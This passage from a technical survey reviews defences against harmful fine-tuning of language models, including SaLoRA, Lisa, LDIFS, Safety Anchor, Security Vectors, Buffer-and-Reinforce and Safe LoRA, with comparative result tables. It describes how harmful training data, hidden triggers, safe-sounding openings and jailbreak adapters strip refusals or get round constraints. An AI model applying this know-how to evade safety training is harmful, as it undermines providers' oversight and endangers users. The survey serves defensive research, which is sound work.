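where B and A are the customer's trainable matrices and C is a safety module that stays frozen. Every change the customer's data makes has to pass through C. Since C also alters the gradients that reach B and A, it makes training harder. To compensate, SaLoRA starts B and A from the part of the weights most relevant to the customer's task, instead of the usual starting values, and W′ holds what remains of the original matrix.

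*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) compares accidental safety loss with SaLoRA and with an ordinary adapter. After rank-32 training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 31.7% of harmful requests harmfully with the ordinary adapter and 4.4% with SaLoRA. The comparison has no SaLoRA result for training on harmful data.

### A common test

These methods are hard to rank from their designers' own results, because each team chose its own models, data and judges. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on the same test while evaluating its own reusable adapter.

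In the main version, a customer trains a rank-32 adapter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes over 1,000 examples. Between 0% and 100% of the examples are harmful requests with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public data set, and the rest are school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The provider's safety data come from a different collection, since a provider cannot know what a customer will upload. A judge model labels the trained model's answers to other BeaverTails prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model has a harmful score of 19.2% and solves 62.8% of the mathematics problems.

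The table gives harmful scores for different shares of harmful data, averaged over three runs, with task accuracy in the last column.

| Method | 0% harmful | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% | Accuracy at 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| SafeInstruct | 7.9% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 74.0% | 69.4% |
| Lisa | 14.7% | 29.9% | 49.9% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
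| AsFT | 21.1% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 68.4% |
| LDIFS | 16.6% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 17.6% | 74.1% |

SafeInstruct did best on the file with no harmful data, where it left the model safer than it was before fine-tuning. It looks like a good choice for a careless customer. At 10% harmful data it still brought the harmful score down to about the base model's level, but at 50% neither it nor Lisa prevented much of the damage.

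The ratio of harmful examples to refusals explains much of this. Ham and colleagues added 100 refusals to the customer's 1,000 examples. When 10% of the file is harmful, there is one harmful example per refusal. At 50% there are five, and at 100% there are ten. The two kinds of example train opposite responses to harmful requests, so the harmful ones have more influence on the model as their share grows. Lisa has the same problem because it spent a fixed 10% of its steps on refusals, however harmful the file was.

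A second experiment suggests that the ratio of refusals to harmful examples matters more than the number of harmful examples. Ham and colleagues enlarged the file from 500 to 2,500 examples while keeping the harmful share at 10%. Their description implies that they also kept refusals at 10% of the file's size, which would have held the ratio at one to one. SafeInstruct's harmful score fell from 29.0% to 19.0%, even though the file contained five times as many harmful examples.

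The difference between the two safety datasets may also contribute. The customer's harmful examples and the test prompts come from BeaverTails, but the provider's refusals do not. A model can fit both sets of examples by refusing requests like the provider's and complying with requests like the customer's, which would count as a failure on the test.

The provider could add more refusals, but it does not know how many it needs. If it could count the harmful examples in a file, it could remove them instead. Adding 1,000 refusals to every file would double the length of training for honest customers and could teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

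Penalizing the model's movement during fine-tuning does not rely on safe examples outnumbering harmful ones. With LDIFS, the harmful score stayed at 16% to 18% even when every example in the file was harmful, slightly below the base model's starting score. With AsFT, it rose slowly to 34%.

Ham and colleagues also criticize SafeInstruct and AsFT because the gradient they measured at the start of training still pointed away from safety under both methods. This is a fair criticism of SafeInstruct but means little for AsFT, whose penalty has no effect until the weights have moved.

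LDIFS is less dependable than the table suggests. With 10% harmful data, its harmful score was 4.1% on Google's Gemma2-9B but 71.0% on Qwen3-4B, where the score with no defence was 72.2%. It is also sensitive to λ. On the Llama model, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the harmful score from 17.2% to 29.7%, and at λ = 1 it was 74.6%. A stronger penalty ought to hold the model closer to its safe starting point, and Ham and colleagues do not explain why the harmful score rose instead. As with Booster, a provider would have to find a good value for each base model by trial.

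### What tighter constraints do to task accuracy

On the mathematics problems, a tighter constraint often made the model safer without the expected loss of accuracy. Raising Lisa's ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut the harmful score from 73.6% to 26.8% and raised accuracy from 66.9% to 69.1%. AsFT also improved on both measures as λ went from 1 to 10. With LDIFS, the model solved about five percentage points more problems than with no defence, even when the customer's file was entirely harmless. The penalty may have kept the model from overfitting the 1,000 examples.

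This did not hold for every task. LDIFS reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 72.5% on AGNEWS, where the model sorts news stories by topic, and from 95.8% to 92.6% on film reviews. The Llama model could already solve most of the mathematics problems before the customer's training, so it did not need to change much. Sorting stories under fixed labels probably requires a larger change, which LDIFS penalises.

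The base model matters as well. AsFT scored 58.0% on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, against 79.6% with no defence, although it barely lowered the Llama model's score. Lisa's effect on performance also varies between studies. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, trained the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a mix of nine parts mathematics, one part harmful data and one part refusals. Lisa produced a safer model than SafeInstruct, but it solved only 16.7% of the test problems, against 35.0% with SafeInstruct.

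A provider therefore can't use the same λ for every job. It could start with a strong constraint and loosen it if accuracy on held-back customer examples is poor, but each attempt requires another training run.

### Protecting refusal words

The methods so far constrain the model's weights or activations. Bach and Tran instead constrain its output, and only for a few words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Their method, safety token regularization, holds the logits of words common in refusals, such as "I", "cannot" and "can't", close to the base model's. For an answer of T tokens it uses

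minimise L_cust + λ · (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ (ℓ_base,t,k − ℓ_t,k)²

where ℓ_t,k is the logit of refusal word k at position t. If the base model gives "cannot" a logit of 8 at some position and the model in training gives it 5, that position adds 3² = 9 to the sum. The provider needs no safety data, since it computes both logits on the customer's own examples.

After rank-32 training on Alpaca, holding only the word "I" steady reduced harmful answers from 31.7% to 0% on Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 14.5% to 1.5% on a Llama 3 model. Bach and Tran also trained on only 100 harmful examples. Llama-2 then gave harmful answers to 62.3% of the test requests with an ordinary adapter and to none with the penalty. For Llama 3, the rate fell from 47.3% to 13.5% when they protected only "I", and to 4.0% when they also protected "cannot". The loss on held-out Alpaca examples barely changed, so the customer's task seems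 to have suffered little.

Two details make these results less useful to a provider. Bach and Tran chose λ separately for each data set, with larger values for risky data, but a provider does not know which files are risky. They also found that protecting randomly chosen words made the model safer, so at least part of the benefit must come from keeping the model's output near the base model's in general, not from protecting refusal words in particular.

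Training could also, in principle, get around the penalty, which fixes the scores of only a few words. It could leave the score of "cannot" unchanged and raise the score of a compliant opening above it. Bach and Tran acknowledge that constraints on single tokens may not be enough for full protection.

### Weighting each part of an answer

A training example can be harmful only in part. For instance, an answer can begin with a refusal, give dangerous instructions and end with a warning. A filter that keeps or drops whole examples will either let the instructions into the training data or discard the refusal and warning along with them.

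Peng and colleagues deal with this by scoring answers piece by piece. They use a guardrail model, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe, and run it repeatedly as the answer grows. Each run produces a number v between 0 and 1, the classifier's estimated probability that the answer so far is safe. The loss for the tokens in that piece is

v · L_CE + (1 − v) · λ · KL(model in training ‖ base model)

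L_CE is the ordinary loss, which trains the model to imitate the example. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's. For a piece with v = 0.95, training mostly pushes the model to imitate the customer's text, while for a piece with v = 0.05 it mostly keeps the model close to what the base model would have written. Peng and colleagues call this method dynamic safety shaping.

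With no defence, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on an entirely harmful file left only 3.3% of its answers safe on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Dropping every example that the guardrail flagged raised this to 79.2%, and dynamic shaping raised it to 89.4%. With a guardrail that missed more harmful examples, the share of safe answers fell by 22.9 points for filtering and 3.8 points for dynamic shaping. When the model was trained with dynamic shaping on the mixture of mathematics, harmful data and refusals, 97.5% of its answers were safe and it solved 35.1% of the mathematics problems, about the same as with SafeInstruct.

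Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the harm:

harm(fine-tuned) ≤ harm(base) + √(2ε) + δ

where ε is the average KL divergence between the two models' answers and δ is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing harmful text. The limit is loose. If ε is 0.02, the middle term already allows a rise of 20 percentage points, and at 0.5 it allows any amount of harm.

The method depends on the guardrail detecting the danger. When every piece of a file looks safe, v is close to 1 throughout, and the loss is nearly that of ordinary fine-tuning. Dynamic shaping should therefore do almost nothing about accidental safety loss from data such as Alpaca, or about examples that encourage obedience without being openly harmful. It suits contaminated files, and a provider could also add refusals to cover the others.

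### Safety Anchor and long training runs

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that most constraints fail if training continues long enough. They trained Llama3.1-8B on film reviews with 10% harmful data for up to 50 passes. The earlier defences in this test, including Lisa and Booster, had harmful scores above 30% within ten passes, and some failed by the fifth.

Their explanation is that many different settings of a large model's weights produce the same behaviour, so if a penalty blocks one route to harmful answers, training produces them by another. To test this, they trained on harmful data while penalising distance from the safe weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training without the penalty moved the weights more than twice as far. In a similar test with a penalty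 on internal activations, the harmful score rose from 12% to 59% while the average change in activations stayed about the same. Harmful training also succeeded in all eight trials that confined it to a very narrow, randomly chosen set of directions, with a different set in each trial.

These results count against any method that relies on distance alone, and they cast doubt on the steady LDIFS scores in Ham and colleagues' test, which used three passes through the data. Lu and colleagues did not include LDIFS in their comparison, but their activation penalty relies on the same principle and worked only early in the run.

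Safety Anchor puts the constraint at the last point before the model chooses a word. In its final layer, the model has a single list of numbers h, the final hidden state, and it scores each possible next token t by multiplying h with that token's own fixed list w_t:

score(t) = h · w_t

However the earlier layers have changed, they can affect the next word only through h. Lu and colleagues call this a bottleneck. Before training, the provider runs a few harmful requests, the anchor prompts, through the base model and stores the final hidden state h_ref at the end of each. During the customer's run it uses

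minimise L_cust + λ · (average over anchors of ‖h_θ(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖²)

where x′ is an anchor prompt. The anchors need no written answers. In the main tests λ was 50, and the provider had eight anchors, drawn at random from a pool of 24 that ranged from bomb-making to tax evasion.

After 20 passes over data that was 10% harmful, Safety Anchor's harmful score averaged 5.7% over four customer tasks, against 70.7% with no defence and 52.5% with Lisa. Average task performance was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% for undefended training. When the harmful share rose to 30%, the harmful score on film reviews was 7.3%. Safety Anchor also remained effective through the 50-pass run. Raising the penalty strength λ from 50 to 200 slightly lowered accuracy on film reviews, from 94.2% to 92.9%.

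This comparison may understate how well Lisa can perform, because Lu and colleagues used its published settings. Ham and colleagues found that changing ρ alone could lower Lisa's harmful score from 55.8% to 26.8%.

The constraint's effectiveness depends on the layer where it is applied. When Lu and colleagues applied the same penalty at different layers, the harmful score was 76.8% at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at layer 32, the last. This fits their argument that any unconstrained layers after the constraint can undo it.

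More surprisingly, a single anchor was enough to bring the score down to about 6%. Lu and colleagues found that the final hidden states of 100 other harmful requests lay at an average squared distance of 2.5 from that of a bomb-making question, compared with 6.8 for harmless inputs. Constraining one point in the cluster seems to constrain its neighbours too. But the harmless inputs were film reviews, which are nothing like requests for dangerous help. A chemistry student's question about explosives might lie much closer to the anchor, and the comparison does not show whether the model would start refusing it.

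The bottleneck argument also applies only to the first token of the reply, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines only that token. Each later token has its own hidden state, which the penalty does not constrain. Peng and colleagues found that harmful examples with a safe-sounding opening defeated an earlier method that protected just the first five tokens. Lu and colleagues did not include examples of this kind in their main tests, but they did test a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches harmful behaviour on. With the trigger present, their method's harmful score was 4.7%, compared with 31.4% for Lisa and 65.7% with no defence.

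In Ham and colleagues' test, customers training on mathematics needed far less training than fifty passes through 1,000 examples to improve. A cap on passes would keep training closer to the conditions in which the weaker constraints worked. It would have to cover repeated jobs too, or a customer could submit the finished model for another round of training.

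## Training a reusable adapter that absorbs harmful updates

Penalties and added refusals work against the harmful examples in a customer's file, but enough harmful data or training overcomes most of these defences. A provider can instead attach a removable module that already gives harmful answers, fine-tune the model on the customer's data with the module in place, and remove the module before serving the model. Because the combined model fits the harmful examples from the start, training on them should add little harmful behaviour to the weights that the customer will use.

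### Security Vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, tested this idea with modules they called security vectors, which are ordinary LoRA adapters. Their argument starts from the size of a training step:

Δθ = −η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which is small when the model already predicts an example well. The gradient with respect to a target token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a safety-trained model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.02, training pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.98. If the module has already raised the probability to 0.95, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The module doesn't make the customer's own kind of answer more likely, so those tokens still get close to their full push.

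Zhou and colleagues trained the module on 100 harmful examples. They alternated several training steps on the module with one on the model's own weights, so that the module would still work after a customer's fine-tuning changed those weights.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 other harmful examples. Across three sets of harmful requests, an average of 55% of answers received the worst grade without the module, and 0% did with it. When they fine-tuned the model on ten examples that urged obedience without being openly harmful, the module reduced the rate from 60% to 0%. The model still learned from these examples to call itself an obedient agent, but it kept refusing harmful requests.

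To check that the model could still learn, the researchers mixed the 1,000 harmful examples with invented profiles of 100 people, which the model had to reproduce in a fixed format. It got every profile right, and none of its answers to harmful requests received the worst grade.

The protection weakened when the customer fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate Zhou and colleagues had used to train the module. They restored the protection by training a new module at the higher rate. A host could therefore train the module at the highest learning rate it offers customers.

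The 100 examples used to train the module and the 1,000 used in the main attack came from the same collection, which made the test easier. In the common test from Ham and colleagues, where the collections differ, Security Vectors still held the harmful score between 22% and 25% at every share of harmful data tested. But the base model scores 19.2% before fine-tuning, and a module that only stops fine-tuning from making the model more harmful cannot bring the score below that.

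### Buffer-and-Reinforce

Buffer-and-Reinforce (Ham et al., ICML 2026) builds on Security Vectors by adding a second adapter that makes the model safer than it was originally. The provider trains both adapters before any customer fine-tunes the model and reuses them for every job on the same base model.

The first is the buffer adapter. Its training uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss on 5,000 harmful requests x with compliant answers y:

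minimise −Σ log p(y | x; θ, θ_B)

The base model's weights θ stay frozen, and only the buffer's weights θ_B change. With the buffer attached, the harmful score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rises from 19.2% to 88.2%. Ham and colleagues call this state temporary jailbreaking, where jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety training. In their version of Security Vectors, a penalty keeps the module from changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests. They omit this penalty when training the buffer because their measurements suggest the model can learn harmless tasks without it.

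The second is the reinforcing adapter, with weights θ_R. The provider trains it while the buffer is attached:

minimise −Σ log p(y | x; θ, θ_B, θ_R)

This time the examples are 2,500 harmful requests paired with refusals and 2,500 everyday requests paired with helpful answers. Both the base model and the buffer stay frozen. Without the helpful answers, the adapter made the model refuse everything.

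Attaching the buffer at this stage probably makes the reinforcing adapter stronger, for the same reason that it weakens harmful training. The base model already refuses most harmful requests, so without the buffer the adapter would learn little from examples of refusals. With the buffer attached, the model complies with nearly nine in ten harmful requests, so it makes large errors on the same examples, and the reinforcing adapter has to learn to correct them.

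When a customer uploads a file, the provider attaches the buffer, leaves the reinforcing adapter off, and trains the customer adapter θ_U:

minimise −Σ log p(y | x; θ, θ_B, θ_U)

Now x and y come from the customer. The provider needs no refusal examples during the run and computes no penalty, so the run takes the same amount of compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

Afterwards the provider removes the buffer and merges the reinforcing adapter with the customer adapter. The customer adapter therefore learns its task alongside a module that is absent when the model is in use. The mathematics results below show no sign that this harms performance on the task.

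### Evidence that harmful gradients are saturated

Zhou and colleagues inferred from their results that harmful gradients shrink. Ham and colleagues measured this, using what they call the safety gradient score. For each layer it is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ · v / ‖v‖

where v is a safety direction, which they took from the weights of an adapter trained to make the model safer. Read gᵢ as the push that example i gives to the layer's weights. A negative score means that the examples push against safety on average. With a safety direction of (0, 1), for example, a push of (0.3, −0.4) scores −0.4, while a push of (0.3, −0.02) scores −0.02 and still moves the weights just as far in the other direction.

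Ham and colleagues computed the score for 1,000 harmful examples and 1,000 mathematics problems in the first half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers. The score was negative for both kinds of data in the ordinary safety-trained model and close to zero for both in the jailbroken model. In the later layers, which earlier work links to general ability, the mathematics problems produced gradients of about the same size and in nearly the same direction in the two models. This suggests that the buffer removes most of the gradient that would weaken safety while keeping the gradient that teaches the customer's task.

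Saturation explains the result for harmful data better than the result for mathematics. The jailbroken model already fits harmful answers, so its loss on them is low. It still has plenty to learn from the mathematics problems, so low loss cannot explain why training on them no longer weakens safety. If harmless examples weaken refusals by making the model more willing to help, a model with the buffer attached may already be about as willing as it can be.

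The score also describes only the start of training, in one model and in the layers where the contrast was clearest. Springer and colleagues' theorem shows that a safe first step is not enough. Longer runs provide more convincing evidence. After ten passes through the customer's 1,000 examples, the harmful score was 9.3%, compared with 8.4% after the usual three. Ten passes is still far fewer than the 50 that Lu and colleagues used to test Safety Anchor.

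### Merging the two adapters

Ham and colleagues worried that adding the reinforcing adapter directly would disturb what the customer adapter had learned, so they removed part of the overlap between the two before merging them.

The customer adapter's weights are W_U = B_U A_U. Whatever the input, its output is some combination of the columns of B_U. A standard technique called QR decomposition rewrites B_U as a product QR, in which the columns of Q have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and cover the same possible outputs. Multiplying any update by QQᵀ then picks out the part of it that lies among those outputs. If W_R is the reinforcing adapter, the merge is

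W̃_R = (I − α QQᵀ) W_R

W_final = W_base + ½ (W_U + W̃_R)

The number α sets how much of the overlap to remove. Using B_U instead of the full matrix W_U takes less computation because B_U has only 32 columns. Ham and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as long as the rows of A_U are linearly independent, which they found to be true in practice.

To illustrate the merge in two dimensions, suppose the customer's update is (1, 0) and the safety update is (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is the safety update's first coordinate, 0.6. Full projection (α = 1) removes the overlap and leaves (0, 0.8), while half-strength projection (α = 0.5) leaves (0.3, 0.8). Averaging each result with the customer's update gives (0.5, 0.4) and (0.65, 0.4).

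The table extends the example to the other values of α, alongside the results Ham and colleagues measured on the Llama model, with 10% harmful data.

| α | Safety update in the example | After averaging | Measured harmful score | Measured task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no projection) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| 0.1 | (0.54, 0.8) | (0.77, 0.4) | 8.4% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.65, 0.4) | 8.7% | 77.2% |
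| 1 | (0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.4) | 8.7% | 76.2% |

Averaging halves the customer's update whatever the value of α. In the example, the customer contributes only 0.5 to the first coordinate of the merged update, and anything above that comes from the safety update. Ham and colleagues average the two updates to keep the combined change from becoming too large. Accuracy did not fall on their mathematics test, but the base model could already solve most of those problems. The halving might be more noticeable to a customer who wants to teach the model new facts or an unusual format.

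Ham and colleagues use α = 0.1. Going from no projection to this setting nearly doubled the harmful score and raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while going from 0.1 to 1 changed little. The large effect at 0.1 is hard to explain, because that setting removes only a tenth of the overlap, and the overlap itself may be small. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 32 randomly chosen directions would contain about 0.8% of an unrelated update's squared length.

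The averaging might explain this better. Ham and colleagues say they "directly added" the reinforcing adapter in the run at α = 0. If that means they added it at full strength, the large difference between the first two rows comes mostly from halving both adapters. The reinforcing adapter's own harmful score was 4.3%, close to the 4.7% in the first row, which fits this reading. A provider using the method should test the averaging and the projection separately, since a harmful score of 4.7% with 74.0% accuracy may suit some services better than 8.4% with 77.5%.

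Three general-purpose ways of merging adapters gave harmful scores between 6.4% and 12.4% in the same setting, with accuracy from 70.9% to 74.8%.

### Results

The next table gives average harmful scores over three runs on the Llama model, with mathematics as the customer's task.

| Method | 0% harmful | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% | Accuracy at 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 69.0% |
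| Security Vectors | 24.3% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 71.3% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 76.6% |

Buffer-and-Reinforce kept the harmful score between 8.1% and 8.8% at every share of harmful data, less than half the base model's score. The score also stayed between 8.2% and 9.1% when the file size varied from 500 to 2,500 examples.

Buffer-and-Reinforce cut the harmful score from 72.2% to 5.5% on Qwen3-4B, where LDIFS had failed, and from 59.1% to 3.0% on Gemma2-9B. With Security Vectors, the harmful scores on these models were 16.9% and 6.5%. Buffer-and-Reinforce also gave slightly higher task accuracy than undefended training on both models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the largest model in the study, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 4.3% with Buffer-and-Reinforce and 33.2% without a defence.

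With the Llama model, accuracy on two other customer tasks stayed close to its level without the defence. It was 88.0% for sorting news stories, compared with 87.8% without the defence, and 93.8% for film reviews, compared with 95.8%. The harmful scores were 7.5% and 10.2%, respectively.

Oddly, the model with the buffer solved more mathematics problems even when the file was entirely harmless, 76.0% against 70.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The undefended model still solved only 71.0% when trained on more data (7,000 examples). Ham and colleagues suggest that the buffer suppresses unhelpful changes that harmless data would otherwise cause. But LDIFS produced almost the same gain without a buffer, so much of the gain may come from changing the model less.

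Ham and colleagues also attacked the finished models with manipulative prompts. In two of the techniques, another model writes a prompt and revises it over several attempts. The success rate fell from 68.4% to 27.0% for one and from 53.0% to 20.0% for the other. The reduced rates are still well above the scores for plain requests, which matters because a hostile customer would have no reason to avoid manipulative prompts.

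### What each part contributes

Ham and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, once with 10% harmful data and once with none. Each cell shows the harmful score, then task accuracy.

| Parts in use | 10% harmful data | Harmless data only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% / 68.4% | 32.6% / 71.3% |
| Buffer alone | 18.0% / 75.4% | 17.8% / 75.1% |
| Buffer and reinforcing adapter, plain merging | 4.7% / 74.0% | 4.3% / 74.1% |
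| Reinforcing adapter alone, plain merging | 9.6% / 67.3% | 3.8% / 68.9% |
| Reinforcing adapter alone, with projection | 21.8% / 56.6% | 8.5% / 75.5% |
| All parts | 8.4% / 77.5% | 8.9% / 76.4% |

The buffer alone held the model at 18.0%, about where it was before fine-tuning. It could not be expected to do better, since it only keeps harmful behaviour out of the customer adapter. The rest of the improvement comes from the reinforcing adapter.

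When the fine-tuning data is harmless, the buffer makes little difference once the reinforcing adapter is added. Projection without the buffer gave a harmful score of 8.5% and 75.5% accuracy, almost the same as the complete method. A provider worried only about careless customers could skip the buffer and avoid the risk of keeping a harmful adapter.

The buffer matters mainly when customer files are contaminated or hostile. Without it, the reinforcing adapter still lowered the harmful score to 9.6% with plain merging, but accuracy was nearly seven points lower than with the buffer. With projection, the score rose to 21.8%. Ham and colleagues attribute this to the customer adapter having already learned harmful behaviour, which the projection then protected as if it were part of the customer's task. This may explain the harmful score, but not why accuracy fell to 56.6%, below the untouched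 base model's 62.8%. These appear to be single runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Absorbing other unwanted traits

The best separate test of the mechanism is *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk. It also attaches a frozen adapter with an unwanted trait, trains a second adapter beside it, and discards the first. The unwanted traits include flattery, hate speech and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The paper tests nine combinations of model, wanted trait and unwanted trait, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

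In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The goal was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. The frozen adapter reduced harmful answers, and the model still learned to answer in French.

Riché and colleagues also tried two control adapters. A random one, with weights of the same overall size, gave about the same results as no protection. One that carried an unrelated trait helped in several cases, but significantly less than one carrying the relevant trait. These results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the safety gradient score, because they rule out the possibility that any frozen adapter would interfere with learning. The relevant adapter worked about as well when its training data came from a different collection as when it matched the task's data. Providers need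 this because they train the adapter without knowing what customers will upload.

In Riché and colleagues' study, where the frozen adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, the model often also learned less of the wanted one. Ham and colleagues' tests would not show this trade-off, because each example in their files is either a harmful request or a mathematics problem, while every example in Riché and colleagues' data shows both traits at once. Real customer data can resemble either. For example, if a company fine-tunes a model on blunt replies to abusive messages, the tone it wants and the behaviour the provider wants to keep out would be in the same sentences. The confidence intervals in Riché and colleagues' study are wide, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

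A simpler version of the method uses a prompt in place of the adapter. The developer instructs the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training, then leaves the instruction out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the developer must know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and that early experiments suggest the method may protect less as training goes on. Later prompts can also bring the behaviour back, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that they did so more strongly when they put the model into an internal state like the one it had been in during training.

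A customer could bypass the safeguard by finding a prompt that revives the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues tested prompts that contradicted the original instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Several revived the trait after prompt-based training, but the basic form of their adapter method added no such triggers. An automated search for other triggers found none that the original model did not already have. The researchers call this weak evidence. Still, there is good reason to expect the difference, because a customer can write a prompt that resembles the missing instruction but can't use a prompt to restore the missing adapter.

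A related method, preventative steering, adds a fixed vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusals when it targets a different trait. Steering against made-up facts lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the model still made up facts most of the time. Steering against flattery had smaller and less predictable effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, safety did not change on one benchmark and improved slightly on a second, but compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on a third.

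Because benchmarks can disagree this much about a closely related method, a provider should not rely on just one to evaluate Buffer-and-Reinforce. Ham and colleagues' main scores all come from one set of harmful prompts and one judge model. Their accuracy tests also don't measure whether the reinforcing adapter makes the model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, because the tests use mathematics problems, film reviews and news stories, which rarely sound dangerous.

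### Weak buffers and leaked buffers

The buffer works only if it makes the model thoroughly harmful. When Ham and colleagues trained both adapters on 100 examples each, the model with the buffer attached had a harmful score of only 23.8%, and the customer's finished model scored 20.8%. With 500 examples each, the model with the buffer attached scored 84.1% and the finished model 11.0%. The reinforcing adapter trained on 100 examples worked reasonably well by itself, with a harmful score of 9.6%, but it could not make up for the weak buffer.

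A high harmful score doesn't guarantee a good buffer. Training the buffer for ten passes instead of three left its score about the same, at 87.5%, but the finished model's harmful score rose slightly to 11.7% and its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69.2%. The choice of training data also matters, and the finished model's harmful score was between 11.9% and 14.1% when three other public collections were used in place of the usual one. One of the three was BeaverTails, the source of the customer's harmful examples, so matching the attacker's data did not help.

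Future models may resist this kind of training. Ham and colleagues tested the buffer on two versions of Llama-3-8B that had been given extra training against manipulative prompts, and it still reached about 87% on both, but neither version was designed to withstand fine-tuning. A base model with real tamper resistance would be harder to jailbreak with a buffer, so a provider might not be able to combine the two safeguards. Current hardening methods are too weak for this to be much of an obstacle.

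It is also unclear whether the method works on the largest commercial models. Ham and colleagues tested models with 4 to 13 billion parameters and lacked the computing budget and access to test much larger ones. Riché and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two of their nine combinations. This is encouraging for the mechanism, but in neither case did they measure whether the model refused harmful requests after a customer fine-tuned it.

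The provider has to keep a small file, the buffer, whose only purpose is to make its model comply with harmful requests. Ham and colleagues warn that anyone with improper access to the buffer could misuse it, and recommend that the provider keep it secure. A stolen buffer saves an attacker only a little work if the base model's weights are public, since ten harmful examples can already do serious damage. If the weights are private, the thief would also need a way to load the buffer into the provider's system.

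An internal mistake may be the more likely danger. If a service loads a separate adapter for each request, a wrong label could put the buffer into a live model. The provider can lower this risk by storing the buffer only on its training machines, since the finished model runs without it. Some services also let customers try versions of their model saved partway through training. The provider would have to detach the buffer from those versions first, or the customer would get a jailbroken model.

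## Restoring safety after the customer's training with a transferable adapter

A provider can also let the customer's training run as usual and then repair the finished model. This can even help with models that customers trained before the provider had any safeguard. A small repair may be enough, since Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten to fifty examples after harmless fine-tuning.

If Δ_cust is the change that the customer's training made to the weights, the repaired model has the form

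θ_served = θ_base + f(Δ_cust) + Δ_safe

The provider can alter the customer's change (the function f), add a safety adapter (Δ_safe), or do both. Buffer-and-Reinforce also ends with such a repair, but the repair works best when the buffer was attached during training.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no data and no training. It uses the same alignment direction as AsFT, the difference V between a layer's weights before and after safety training, but applies it to the finished customer adapter ΔW:

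ΔW′ = C ΔW, with C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The provider makes this change only in layers where ΔW and CΔW point in clearly different directions, which means that their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ.

Hsu and colleagues describe C as a fast approximation to a projection onto the safety subspace, the set of directions that V spans. The exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, takes about 250 times as long to compute and did slightly worse in their tests. It also reduces to the identity matrix when V is square and invertible, so applying it then changes nothing.

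The fast version also shrinks the adapter. When V is square, the fast version's average scaling factor equals the typical (root-mean-square) change that safety training made to a single weight, which is normally far below 1. Safe LoRA may therefore nearly delete the customer's adapter in the layers it affects, except for any part that lies along V's strongest directions.

The results on purely harmful data fit this reading. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 95.8% of harmful requests without any of the usual refusal phrases. When Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, the rate fell to 3.0%, the same as the base model's, and the MT-Bench conversation score returned to about the base model's level. Projecting every layer works well when the customer has no performance on a legitimate task to lose, but a provider would have to know that beforehand.

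In a harder test, Hsu and colleagues trained the same model on a mix of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then projected about 11% of the adapter's layers. The rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. The base model scored 34%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of layers, which halved its rate from 20.6% to 10.3%. They warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

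### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test to find suspect layers, but blend those layers with a safety adapter:

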